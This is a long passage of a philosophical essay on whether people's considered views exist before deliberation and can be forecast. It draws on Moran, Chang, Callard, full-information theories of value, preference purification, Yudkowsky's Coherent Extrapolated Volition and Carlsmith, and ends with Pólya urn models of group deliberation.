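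To find out, researchers would have to combine Macy's design with Fishkin's by drawing several full panels from one population and keeping them apart, with different speakers and equally fair briefings. The Korean committee had 5,981 people willing to take part and used 500, so in principle it could have filled eleven such panels. VnExpress reports a margin of error of 3.6 points for the committee's survey, which accounts for chance differences in who joined the panel but not in what they heard.

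With eleven panels, the committee could have estimated both. At the usual 95% level, a margin of 3.6 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.8, or a variance of 3.4. Suppose the eleven panels' final votes had a standard deviation of 5 points, or a variance of 25. Subtracting 3.4 for sampling would leave 21.6 for differences in the process, a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. With an average vote of 59.5% for finishing the reactors, about one panel in forty would have voted to stop. With an average of 52%, roughly a third would have.

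## Whether reaching a view is part of holding it

Suppose the undecided residents of Ana's valley split much as their neighbours did, like the undecided members of the Korean panel, and a forecaster correctly predicted each of their votes. Someone who believes in constitutive construction could accept all this and still say that Ana had no view of the reservoir until she settled the question. Experiments can't decide whether that is true, so the case for it has to be philosophical. The philosophers who defend versions of it mostly write about guilt, love, careers and music, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to a dam.

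### Putting a concern into words

When a neighbour asks Ana why the waterline on the map upset her, she first says she would miss the exercise. She sees at once that this is wrong, because a treadmill would not console her. After a few more attempts, she says the river path is where she stopped feeling like a newcomer.

The philosopher Charles Taylor thinks a sentence like that partly reports her concern and partly shapes it. It has to be faithful to something, or she would have had no reason to reject the remark about exercise. But before, she had only a largely inarticulate sense that the path mattered, and the words give it a definite form. Taylor made this argument in "What Is Human Agency?", which he developed from a 1976 paper, according to *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*. His main subject there was "strong evaluation", in which people judge their desires as worthy or unworthy,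 not only as stronger or weaker. A resident who would be ashamed to give up the valley for a lower water bill is evaluating strongly.

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran agrees with Taylor that a person's understanding of her own feelings has a role that nobody else's has, but he thinks Taylor's language blurs several claims. A new description changes nothing unless the person believes it. Ana could call her attachment to the river snobbery as an exercise and feel exactly as before. If she came to believe it, the attachment would probably weaken, but a new feeling would then have replaced the earlier one without changing what the earlier one had been. This is causal construction, which is compatible with forecasting.

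Believing some self-descriptions does make them true. Anyone who thinks she is ambivalent is ambivalent to some degree, because doubting that she is wholehearted makes her less so. But people who think they are wholehearted can be mistaken. So when Ana sincerely tells the official that she is undecided, it is hard to contradict her, whereas a resident who says his mind is made up may discover on the third weekend that it wasn't.

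Moran also accepts a more modest constitutive claim. He compares two people who are grateful to a benefactor. One regards his gratitude as simple, and the other regards his as mixed with resentment. Even if the second man is wrong about himself, the two are in different states, because gratitude is a person's whole orientation towards someone and includes what he makes of it. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who knows that Ana loves the river, but not whether she thinks that love should count against a city's need for water, knows only part of her attitude. But he could learn the rest by asking her more questions, so this claim is no great obstacle to prediction.

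### Making up one's mind

Moran starts from an ambiguity in the sentence "I don't know what I want." It can mean that a person has a definite desire she can't identify, or that she hasn't formed one yet. She can resolve the first kind of uncertainty by discovering a fact about herself, but she can resolve the second only by making up her mind.

Moran connects this with the way people ordinarily answer questions about their beliefs. Gareth Evans pointed out that someone who is asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war thinks about the world, not about herself. Moran calls this transparency: she answers the question "do I believe it?" by answering the question "is it true?" As Lucy O'Brien points out, a statement about one's own belief can't meet this condition if it is based on evidence about oneself. Moran treats transparency as a requirement that rational people try to live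 up to, but he doesn't think people always meet it. Someone with a phobia of harmless spiders, for example, knows from her racing heart that she is afraid, since nothing about the spiders supports the fear.

To show what is missing when they fail, Moran describes a patient in therapy who learns that she feels betrayed by someone. She has overwhelming evidence of this and doesn't doubt it, but she can't arrive at the feeling by thinking about the man and what he did. If her therapist pointed out that the man had done nothing wrong, she could agree and add that this was irrelevant to what she felt. Moran argues that more evidence would not help her, even if she had perfect and immediate access to everything in her mind, because she would still be reporting the attitude without being able to endorse it.

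Moran's second example is a man who tosses a coin to decide whether to take a job. He agrees beforehand that heads will mean yes, gets heads, and tosses again "to make sure". The coin had only the authority he gave it, so a second toss can't confirm anything. Moran thinks someone makes the same mistake if she reaches a conclusion and then looks for evidence of whether she really has.

### Vague ends, close calls and unfamiliar values

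Moran says that people have to settle questions, but he doesn't say what they have to settle them with. Henry Richardson's work on practical reasoning describes the most common case, in which a person's ends are too vague to decide anything. Ana wants to protect the river and wants the city to have enough water. Richardson thinks she can make progress by specifying these ends, which means adding details about what, where, when and for whom. "Protect the river" might become "keep the river flowing through the valley unless the city can't supply its homes any other way". Whatever meets the specific end also meets the vague one, so she hasn't abandoned what she started with. But she could have specified it in several other ways, and the vague end didn't determine which.

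Sometimes more detail doesn't help. Suppose that by the third weekend Ana knows everything relevant and still finds neither option better, but would be appalled if the authority tossed a coin. Tossing a coin would be reasonable if the options were equally good. In *Hard Choices*, Ruth Chang (2017) argues that two options can be "on a par", a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equal. A bowl of lemon sorbet tastes better than a saucer of mud, so the difference between them has a size and favours the sorbet. The difference in tastiness between the sorbet and itself is zero. The sorbet and a slice of apple pie do differ in tastiness, since one is tart and refreshing and the other sweet and comforting, but the difference favours neither.

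Chang thinks that in such cases people can create a reason by committing themselves. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang (2013) argues that if you commit yourself to Harry, his need for a kidney becomes a reason for you to give him one of yours, because you willed it to be one. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, Chang (2009) argues that people sometimes use such acts to make it true that they have most reason to do one thing rather than another. A forecaster who knew every reason Ana had before she committed herself would find that they permitted either verdict.

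This is the most radical of the proposals and the least secure. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang grants that a power to create reasons by willing them seems mysterious. The proposal also suits a public question less well than a love affair, because on her account the reasons people create by willing apply only to themselves. Ana's commitment to the river gives a family in the city no reason to go short of water, and the family could fairly ask her for a reason that applies to them.

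In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Agnes Callard (2018) considers how people can work towards values they don't yet have. She adapts a dilemma from Galen Strawson. If my new values follow from my old ones, I haven't really changed, and if they don't, the change is an accident rather than my own doing. Callard replies that a person can have an inkling of a value and try to grasp it better. Someone learning to love classical music goes to concerts that bore her, imitates people who hear more than she does, and can say only years later that this was what she was after. Callard calls this aspiration, and contrasts it with an investment banker who left Wall Street for clown school. He had wanted to be a clown since he was a teenager, so he had little to learn about what he valued.

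Ana's interest in the orchards might grow in this way if she spent several winters helping the farmer graft his trees. Three weekends would give her an inkling at most. Callard's argument still bears on extrapolation, because some philosophers hold that people have reason to do whatever they would arrive at by reasoning correctly from their present desires. In the abstract of *Proleptic Reasons*, another of her essays, Callard denies that learning a new value fits this pattern. But she allows that the learner's new self may still have an ordinary causal explanation. A music teacher who has watched hundreds of beginners may predict quite well which new students will come to love Bach, even though nothing those students value now implies that they will.

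### The shared argument

The work of Taylor, Moran, Richardson, Chang and Callard suggests an argument that pollsters can't predict considered views, though none of them set out to show this and they disagree about a good deal.

1. To hold a considered view, a person needs an answer that she is prepared to give as her own, which is more than a tendency to give it.
2. She has such an answer only if she has settled the question, for example by weighing the reasons, specifying a vague end or committing herself.
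3. Neither other people nor evidence about what she is like can settle it for her.
4. So until she settles it she has no considered view, even if it is already certain which one she will reach.

Moran comes closest to accepting all of this. In step 2, "has settled" could mean that the person reached her answer in the past, that she accepts it now, or that she is ready to defend it when someone objects. These usually go together, so we need unusual cases to tell them apart.

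### A verdict implanted overnight

The earlier surgeon gave Ana only the words and the vote. Suppose a better surgeon gives her the verdict, the reasons for it, their links to things she already cares about, and the ability to respond to objections, but no false memories. At breakfast a neighbour asks what she thinks of the reservoir. She considers the pipes, the river and the dry summers, and says that the authority shouldn't build it. When the neighbour says that mending the pipes would take twenty years, she thinks again and becomes less sure.

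She seems to hold a view. She answers by thinking about the reservoir, which meets Moran's test, and she treats the neighbour's objection as something she has to answer. If she does hold one, a history of deliberation isn't necessary for holding a view, unless her moment's thought over breakfast counts as one. She weighed nothing while she slept, so she may not have had a considered view then, but she gets one very quickly.

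Ana's acceptance of the verdict would count for less if the surgeon had also given her a new love of orchards. Callard points out that people can't neutrally assess one of their values while relying on it, and Ana would be judging the implanted verdict with an implanted value. The same is true to some extent of everyone, since we acquired our first values in childhoods that other people managed. The surgery clearly damages the authority of her vote. A council that won a referendum by operating on the voters would have no right to act on the result, even if every voter sincerely defended it. The history of a view matters mainly to the moral premise about decisions made in people's name.

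### Reasons long forgotten

Now suppose that Ana deliberated properly over three weekends fifteen years ago. The authority revives the plan, and she remembers opposing it but can't remember why.

This is common. Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people rarely keep track of the reasons for their beliefs, and would clutter their minds if they tried. It would be odd to say that Ana's view disappeared when she forgot about the pipes. She may also be right to rely on it. Richard Holton, whom Callard discusses, argues that it can be rational to stick to a resolution without reopening the question, since the earlier decision may have been made in better conditions.

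Whether she still holds the view depends on how she would respond to evidence against it. If she learned that the city had mended every pipe and was still running short of water, she might say that she had better think about the dam again. Or she might shrug and say that she is simply someone who opposes it. In the second case she is talking about herself much as the patient in therapy does, and having deliberated well fifteen years ago doesn't mean she still holds the view. Endorsing it isn't enough either if she is only repeating her old answer. She needs to be ready to defend or reconsider the view when it is challenged, even if she can't give her reasons immediately.

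### Reading an accurate report

In the last case, Ana has not deliberated at all. She receives a correct report that she would oppose the reservoir after three weekends of deliberation. We make the large assumption that reading it doesn't change what she would have concluded. If she believes the report, does she now oppose the reservoir?

If the report contains only the verdict, she seems to have learned a fact about herself. If someone asks her why the authority shouldn't build the dam, she can say only that she would apparently think so. She and the Ana who had the operation both have a true belief about where deliberation leads, but she is in a worse position because she doesn't grasp any of the reasons against the dam. Of the three cases, this one best supports the constitutive claim.

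But she can also treat the report as some evidence about the reservoir itself, as she would treat a good doctor's opinion about a treatment, because she learns from it that someone with her concerns judged the reservoir a mistake after hearing the evidence. If she opposes the dam on that basis, she is thinking about the dam and not about herself, and she would reconsider if she learned that the report had used bad rainfall data. She then holds a view, though a thin one that rests on trust. Callard observes that people learning a value can't leave the learning to a mentor the way patients can leave medical knowledge to their doctors. This kind of deference therefore seems adequate for judging how fast the pipes leak, but poor for judging whether a city may flood a place where people live.

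If the report also gave the reasons she would have found convincing, Ana could weigh them and make up her mind in an afternoon. But she can't make up her mind merely by taking note of the report.

### Objections, and what is left

People often learn what they value from evidence about themselves. Ana was surprised by how much the map upset her. Moran describes a man who notices that he feels something like jealousy when he sees a certain woman with other people, and has to work out what the feeling is. In his later *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear* (2004), Moran agrees that people sometimes have to look at themselves from the outside, as when someone wonders whether his past failures mean that he shouldn't take on a burdensome task. Corbi (2007) goes further, arguing that much of what Moran assigns to the outside view takes place within deliberation. That seems right about Ana's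 reaction to the map. Her distress is a fact about her, but she also asks whether the path is worth being distressed about, and her answer goes into her verdict.

Deliberation also often feels like finding something out. This feeling is weaker evidence that people discover their views than it seems, because someone thinking about pipes and rivers is learning about them and may not notice that she is also making up her mind. Even Chang, who gives the will the largest role, says people can discover that they committed themselves long ago without ever deciding to.

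The most damaging objection is that people hold many views they never settled for themselves. Jane Heal argued against Moran that factors beyond our control form our minds to a considerable extent. Moran concedes that most beliefs never pass through deliberation. He claims only that people can sometimes reach a conclusion by assessing reasons, and that their beliefs normally respond to such reasons. The apricot farmer probably never settled whether his family's land was worth keeping. He grew up thinking it was and would defend that view to anyone, so it would be absurd to deny that he holds it.

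So step 2 is false if settling a question means going through an episode of deliberation. A weaker version survives, in which a person holds a considered view only when she has an answer that responds to reasons and that she treats as hers to defend or give up. The farmer meets this condition, and so does Ana after the operation. Ana on the first day doesn't, however predictable she is, because she would tell anyone who asked that she had no answer to defend.

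This weaker claim is compatible with much of what the forecaster does. Moran borrows an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a woman says that she is going for a walk while someone else knows that she won't. Both are talking about the same walk, though she speaks from her intention and he speaks from evidence. Likewise, the forecaster can use evidence to predict the view Ana will defend in three weeks. He would be mistaken only if he said that she already holds that view, or that his being right has spared her from having to reach it.

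### Groups

The claim is in some ways stronger for organised groups. Suppose three board members must decide whether to build a reservoir. They agree that they should build it only if the city faces a water shortage and a reservoir is the only remedy. One member thinks both conditions are met. Another accepts that there is a shortage but thinks there are other remedies, and the third thinks a reservoir would be the only remedy but sees no shortage. Each condition has majority support, but two of the three members oppose building.

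Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. Someone who knew each member's opinions perfectly would still not know what the board thought, because the board has no view until it adopts one by voting on either the reasons or the conclusion. This is true even if that person could predict which vote the board would hold. After adopting a view, the board can also answer for it, since its chair can give reasons and its members can reopen the question.

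The region's two million people have no such procedure until they hold a referendum, and no one can answer for all of them. When a newspaper reports that the region opposes the dam, it usually means that most people there oppose it. The constitutive claim then applies to each person separately, and the region has nothing further to settle as a group.

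## Is there a fact about what people would have concluded?

A forecaster can accept that Ana has no view of the reservoir on the first day and still claim that she would oppose it after deliberating. That claim describes Ana as she is now, much as "fragile" describes a glass nobody has dropped. According to several theories in philosophy, economics and artificial intelligence, what is good for people, or what others should do for them, depends on what they would want if they knew more or thought more clearly. Critics have asked for decades whether there is always a fact about what someone would want under those conditions, and their arguments apply to the forecaster's claim too.

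### What a better-informed Ana would want

People often want things that would disappoint them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. People can also have no desire for things they would enjoy, as when someone who would love pineapple has never tasted it and doesn't want to. If a person's good depended on what they want now, the marriage would be good for the woman, but pineapple wouldn't be good for the person who has never tried it.

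Full-information accounts avoid this result by appealing to what the person would want if she knew what her options were like. The philosopher Richard Brandt counts only the desires that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton asks what a fully informed version of the person would want her actual self to want. A fully informed Ana would know how fast the city's pipes leak, what a dry August is like in a fourth-floor flat, and how it feels to live beside a reservoir where there used to be a river.

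In papers published between 1988 and 1995, David Velleman, Connie Rosati and Sobel himself doubted that anyone could know all this at once. Sobel pointed out that to compare all her possible first kisses, a person would have to know what each would be like for someone who had never been kissed, but after experiencing one she could no longer experience another in that way. Rosati doubted that a person could take up a single point of view from which to compare every life she might lead. Velleman pointed out that the same fact can be presented vividly in more than one way, and that what people want may depend on the presentation. For example, a photograph of a drowned orchard and a table of crop losses could both inform Ana accurately but leave her with different desires.

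David Enoch raised a different problem in 2005. Full-information theorists think that a person's desires make things good for her. Enoch argued that they therefore have no good reason to improve those desires first, since nothing independent of those desires could make them right or wrong. By comparison, it makes sense to put a fresh battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the time were simply whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong.

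Sobel replied with the example of an ice cream tasting. Someone trying to find out which flavour she likes best will clean her palate between spoonfuls and vary the order, in case the first flavour mixes with her toothpaste. She can design this test without knowing which flavour will win. The test has to get right how each flavour tastes, not which flavour is best. In Sobel's view, a desire based on a false picture of an option is not fully a desire for that option. Enoch continued the argument in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and Jurjako, in *Normative Reasons*, has since offered two more ways to justify idealizing.

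Sobel's reply gives a theorist good grounds for correcting Ana's belief that the water will reach the school, but it helps less with the rest of her verdict. Someone who knows how two ice creams taste usually knows which she prefers. But Ana could understand the river and the dry summers perfectly and still have to decide how much a city may ask of the people in a valley. If more than one answer is open to her at that point, no further information will determine which she reaches.

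### Preferences with the mistakes removed

Preference purification, in which economists correct people's choices for mistakes, is a version of the same idea. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) begins with cases where the mistake is hard to identify. In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some students said how much money they would take instead of a coffee mug. Others first received a mug and then said what they would sell it for. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. People feel losses more strongly than gains. This explains the gap, but an economist can't tell from it whether the sellers asked too much or the choosers too little.

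Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggest that a decision is bad if the person wouldn't have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. They apply this standard to a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent. The manager has to put something at the front of the counter, so Thaler and Sunstein want her to arrange the food to make customers better off by their own judgment.

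Infante and colleagues imagine a customer called Joe, who is more likely to take cream cake when it is at the front. They then give Joe the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi, and ask whether the cake's position would still affect his choice. It might, because he could not use these abilities to work out how much he wants cake, and if he likes cake and salad about equally, he may still choose whichever he notices first. Infante and colleagues argue that economists who expect a stable answer are picturing a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, without explaining how that agent forms its preferences.

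They don't object to every correction. When energy suppliers sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, a customer who chooses a more expensive one has made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, whereas an apple and a Mars bar have no objective ranking. In another study they describe, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later, and more of them picked unhealthy snacks if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry. An economist who wanted to remove the effect of the time of day would have to decide at what time the workers knew what they wanted.

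Purification comes closest to the forecaster's problem in the case of an unconscious patient. Her doctor has to choose a treatment using only her answers to an earlier survey about risky medical outcomes, and those answers contradict each other. Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker would ideally interview her and ask her to reconsider them. Since that is impossible, they propose fitting a psychological model to the answers, with separate terms for common biases such as an excessive fear of losses. The doctor then sets the biases to zero and chooses the treatment that the corrected model ranks highest. This always produces an answer, but the answer depends on treating the fear of losses as a bias. The patient might have decided, on reflection, that she did mind losing her sight more than she would value gaining it.

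The philosopher Daniel Hausman published a reply, and Infante and colleagues acknowledged in *'On the Econ within'* that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they were criticizing. A later defence, *The Econ Within or the Econ Above*, separates procedural from structural rationality, roughly the difference between reasoning well and having attitudes that fit together. On this account, purification needs only the structural kind, so economists don't have to imagine a perfect reasoner inside each customer. That answers the psychological objection, but coherence alone doesn't identify a purified price, because the students could make their prices for mugs fit together at $3.12, $7.12 or any figure in between.

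Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel are more cautious. They would rank one option above another only when a person chooses it under all the conditions that shouldn't matter. If a worker takes an apple over celery at every hour of the day, they would rank the apple higher. If he takes the apple over a Mars bar only after lunch, they would leave that pair unranked. To get more rankings, they would also discard choices people made when they couldn't attend to the facts or process them properly. Infante and colleagues call the basic rule rather unhelpful because it leaves so many pairs unranked, but it does keep economists from reporting preferences that may not exist.

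### What humanity would want if people knew more

The most ambitious theory of this kind is in Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay about what a superintelligent machine should be built to do. Yudkowsky starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. A friend who knows that the diamond is in box B can reasonably say that Fred, in a sense, wants box B. Yudkowsky gradually extends this idea to what Fred would want if he thought for longer, were more the person he wished he were, and had developed alongside other people rather than alone. The machine would act on the wishes that humanity would share after this extrapolation.

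Yudkowsky expected the extrapolation to go wrong in some cases and defined three quantities to describe how.

*Spread* is how unpredictable an extrapolated wish is. If there is a 30% chance that a person will want a banana tomorrow, her extrapolated wish about bananas has some spread, whether the uncertainty comes from real randomness, facts nobody knows, or a calculation too long to carry out.

*Muddle* is self-contradiction. A person who wouldn't want the banana if she got it, and would complain if she didn't, is muddled about bananas.

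*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as she is now. Ana would accept at once that she would change her mind about the school if she saw the correct waterline, so the distance is short. It would be longer for a wish she could accept only after years of education, and longest for one she would find incomprehensible.

These quantities limit what the machine may do. Strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes counts most, and a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That is a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but probably not a good reason to fill people's lives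 with cheesecake now. Where humanity's future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, the machine should leave the options open. If there is too much spread and muddle, an early version of the machine should stop rather than guess.

So the proposal doesn't assume a verdict on every question. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the essay obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, and one of the main problems with the idea is that human values may not converge. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* still restricts the proposal to whatever most extrapolated people would predictably want. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, even if they kept disagreeing about other things.

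Under the same rule, a water authority could drop a plan to flood the valley without rehousing anyone if every plausible version of the residents would reject it, even if nobody can say which of the remaining plans they would choose. The rule keeps the authority from acting on a verdict that doesn't exist, but it helps least with close questions, where people most want a forecast.

### Who decides which conditions are better?

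The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had long treated a view of this kind as his best guess about the nature of value. In 2021 he explained why it troubled him.

One of his examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about it can predict that it would convert her too. She would call the effect brainwashing before reading the novel and an insight afterwards. Full-information theorists have to say whether her ideal self has read it. They can't decide this by asking which of her selves is right about what is valuable, because they think her ideal self's attitudes determine what is valuable for her.

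She might use her present attitudes to decide which conditions are ideal. But she may be as torn about how to reflect as about anything else, and these attitudes would then escape the scrutiny that all her others receive. If she lets her ideal self decide instead, the argument is circular, like a vote on which voting system to use. It is also not enough for her ideal self to approve of how she was formed, since a thoroughly brainwashed person may approve of the brainwashing. Carlsmith also considers adding checks, so that ten copies of a person could think for a thousand years and accept no step that another ten copies would reject, but he finds no reason to stop at ten copies or a thousand years.

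Carlsmith also worries about indeterminacy. If a person reads the same books and has the same experiences in a different order, she may arrive at different values. A version of her with full information would need a mind so large that its recommendations might make no sense to her. Carlsmith imagines such a version of himself urging him to fill the world with patterns of light he can't understand instead of happy puppies. He doesn't know whether this being has seen something precious or has gone badly wrong, and he suspects there may be no answer.

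Carlsmith's last worry is that the view makes people too passive. Suppose Ana resolves to do whatever she would do if she were fully informed, and then becomes fully informed. She asks herself what she would do and finds that she hasn't decided. More introspection won't help, because there is no answer to find until she chooses. Carlsmith concludes that people sometimes have to create their values, and that they can also reject an ideal self they don't like. When a friend worried that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, Carlsmith replied that the friend didn't have to obey it.

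Passivity and circularity are mainly reasons to doubt that a hypothetical verdict has authority over anyone, and a forecaster may still predict it correctly. Ana can't decide by predicting herself, but someone else may correctly predict what she will decide. Carlsmith allows for this, since he imagines accurately forecasting what the novel would do to him and says only that the forecast wouldn't settle whether to read it. Indeterminacy is the worry that there may be no such verdict to predict.

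Horne pressed this last point in 2022 with an invented environmentalist called Greenie. Full information and perfect consistency could turn her into a conservationist, a climate scientist, an investment banker who funds green technology, or an eco-terrorist. Each would have developed from Greenie's present concerns, and some would find the others repulsive. Choosing the one closest to the present Greenie would require picking among many measures of closeness, and it would be odd to give her present self so much weight when its ignorance was the reason for idealizing. Horne thinks some rule for voting among the ideal selves would probably produce a winner, but that the real Greenie would have little reason to care about the result of such a remote calculation.

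Horne proposes that Greenie should follow the ideal self she would choose if she could survey them all. This leaves the final decision to the actual person and resembles how people pick role models. But as Horne recognizes, it requires a definite answer to which self she would choose. If her choice would vary with the order in which she met the candidates, the original problem returns.

### Would careful reflection converge?

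No one has observed whether people's views converge after a thousand years of reflection, so the recent debate about convergence is mostly about what to do without that evidence.

Carlsmith thinks convergence is possible but won't assume it. He suggests that limited agreement may be enough for many purposes. For example, very few of the people he might become would devote themselves to eating bricks, so he can be fairly sure that doing so would be a mistake, whatever else they disagree about.

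A more hopeful argument is that it makes sense to bet on convergence. If all good ways of reflecting lead to the same conclusions, a person who sticks to her present convictions risks missing them. If they don't, no conclusion is better than any other, and she loses nothing by reflecting. In a reply to Carlsmith, Lukas Gloor objected that only someone who has few convictions to begin with loses nothing. If the apricot farmer reflects on his attachment to the land in a way that could have led to any conclusion, and happens to abandon it, he has given up something he thought worth defending and may have gained only an arbitrary conclusion.

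Another reader of Carlsmith proposed going in small steps, each of which the person would approve before the next. For example, almost anyone would agree that she should judge the reservoir after a night's sleep and without threats from a developer. The same reader conceded that even simple steps can favour some of a person's conflicting desires over others, and that those steps soon run out.

The evidence from real deliberation covers only these early steps. Randomly assigned groups at a deliberative poll mostly end up with similar views, but they share experts and briefing papers and have only a weekend. Their agreement doesn't show that people would agree about the foundations of ethics after unlimited reflection. But there may still be a fact about what Ana would conclude in three weeks, even if philosophers' doubts about unlimited reflection are justified. A forecaster has to assess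 convergence separately for each question and each set of standards.

### Agreement, dependence and chance

Suppose we specify every detail of a process, including who speaks, in what order, which papers people read and how long they have. Three situations are then possible, and they differ in what a forecast can be correct about.

In the simplest case, which we can call *agreement*, every admissible process would leave Ana opposed to the reservoir. A forecaster who says "Ana would oppose it" is then right without qualification, just as someone would be right to say that a sugar cube would dissolve in any cup of tea.

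In a case of *dependence*, each fully specified process would produce one definite verdict, but the verdicts differ. Perhaps Ana would oppose the reservoir if the farmer spoke on the first weekend and support it if the family from the city did. "Ana would oppose it" is then incomplete, like "the journey takes two hours" when there are two routes. A forecaster can say something true by naming the process, or by reporting that most of the admissible processes lead to opposition, if he also says how he counted them. If the authority has already printed the programme, he can predict the result of that programme. If it cancelled the meetings before choosing a programme, nothing determines which process his forecast is about.

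Finally, even a fully specified process may leave the result to chance: the same people hearing the same speeches could have reached different conclusions. Philosophers disagree about how to describe such cases. Suppose nobody tosses a certain fair coin. On David Lewis's theory, it is false that the coin would have landed heads if tossed, and also false that it would have landed tails. On Robert Stalnaker's, it would have landed heads or tails, but it is indeterminate which. Both theories allow it to be true that the coin would have had a 50% chance of landing heads. Similarly, if the meetings never take place, "Ana would have had a 70% chance of opposing the reservoir" may be true even if "Ana would have opposed it" is not.

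How a case is classified depends partly on how much detail the description of the process includes. Suppose Ana's verdict turns on whether the farmer has a cold that Saturday. This is dependence if we count his health as part of the process, but it looks like chance if we leave it out. Yudkowsky's spread covers both, which is reasonable for a machine that has to act without being able to foresee the cold. But ignorance of the farmer's health doesn't mean that there is no fact about what Ana would conclude. There is no such fact only if something remains open after every relevant detail is fixed, or if there is no reason to pick one set of details over another.

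A forecast about many people can be firm even when each person's verdict is a matter of chance. If a thousand residents each had an independent 70% chance of ending up opposed, the number opposed would average 700, with a standard deviation of about 14, and a majority in favour would be almost impossible. But residents who deliberate together don't reach their verdicts independently, because one good speech can sway everyone in the hall and people repeat what they have heard.

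### The Pólya urn

A simple model named after the mathematician George Pólya shows how much this repetition can matter. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats the process. The balls stand for arguments that residents are ready to make, red against the reservoir and blue for it. Each time someone makes an argument, a listener picks it up and may use it later, which is like adding another ball of that colour.

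The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn now has two red balls and one blue, so the chance of a second red is two thirds. The chance of two reds is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or one third. By the same reasoning, the chance of two blues is one third, which leaves one third for one of each. After two draws, the urn is equally likely to contain one, two or three red balls out of four. The pattern continues, and after a hundred draws every number of red balls from 1 to 101 is equally likely.

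Within a single run, though, the share of red balls settles down. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, adding one more changes that share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Mathematicians have proved that the share approaches a limit with probability 1. One run might settle at 83% red and another at 12%. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

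Someone who saw only the later part of a run at 83% would see a very stable share and could easily suppose it had been there all along. Even a record of every draw wouldn't correct this, because draws from Pólya's urn have exactly the same probabilities as draws from a second urn whose red share was picked at random beforehand and which is so large that adding or removing a ball makes no difference. To tell the two apart, we would have to restart each urn from its original position, because the large urn would return to the same share and Pólya's urn almost certainly wouldn't. For the same reason, the stability of residents' views after deliberation is poor evidence that they held those views before it.

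With 20 red balls and 10 blue at the start, the red share is two thirds. The next draw raises it to 21/31 with a probability of two thirds and lowers it to 20/31 with a probability of one third, so on average it stays at two thirds. The limit therefore also averages two thirds. Its variance is the starting red share times the starting blue share, divided by one more than the starting number of balls, or (2/3 × 1/3)/31, so its standard deviation is about 0.08. Red ends up in the majority in about 97% of runs.

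The final share in this urn still depends on the draws, because nothing fixed it at the start. But a forecaster who said that most of the balls would end up red would almost always be right. If the residents resemble this urn, the authority could predict which side will win, but not by how much.

The starting proportion isn't enough to predict the outcome. An urn with two red balls and one blue also starts at two thirds red, but its long-run share of red has a standard deviation of 0.24, and blue ends up in the majority a quarter of the time. A poll that finds two thirds of residents leaning against the reservoir would look the same in either case, so the forecaster also needs to know how much it would take to shift them. Waiting also helps. An urn that started with one ball of each colour and has since produced 19 reds and 9 blues now contains 20 and 10, and its future is as predictable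 as if it had started that way.

Real residents also criticise each other's arguments, and a small change to the urn gives a rough idea of the effect. If each drawn ball goes back with one of the *other* colour, as if every argument prompted somebody in the hall to think of an answer, the red share settles at one half in every run, whatever the starting mixture. Chance still determines each draw, but the runs all agree in the end, so a verdict can be wholly the product of a random process and still be wholly predictable. Neither urn is a realistic model of a public meeting, since balls don't vary in quality as arguments do. But if organisers want the outcome to depend less on who speaks first, making sure that somebody answers each argument seems a sensible start.

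### True, but held by nobody

People who object that a forecast of considered views predicts something that never exists could be making either of two logically independent claims. They could mean that nobody ever holds the predicted view, or that nothing determines in advance which view people would reach.

Suppose every admissible process would leave Ana opposed to the reservoir, but the authority cancels the meetings. It is still true that she would have opposed it, although she never does. Likewise, the unconscious patient may have been certain to refuse a treatment if asked, and that remains true if she never wakes. Now suppose the meetings go ahead, their result is a matter of chance, and Ana ends up opposed. Anyone who predicted this turned out to be right. But nothing on the first day settled that she would oppose the reservoir, so a forecaster could have known then at most how likely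 she was to do so.

If the deliberation never happens and people don't reach the predicted view in some other way, it is correct to object that the forecast describes a view nobody ever comes to hold. But this doesn't show that the forecast is false, just as the fact that nobody drops a glass doesn't show that it wouldn't have broken if dropped.

A critic who says the forecast has nothing to be right about must argue that there is no fact about what people would conclude. That is much harder, and it can't be done for all questions at once. The argument works against the unqualified claim that Ana would oppose the reservoir in two cases. In the first, different processes would lead her to different verdicts, and nothing singles out one process as the relevant one. In the second, her verdict is a matter of chance and the meetings never happen. Even in these cases, the argument doesn't work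 against a forecaster who specifies the process or gives a probability.

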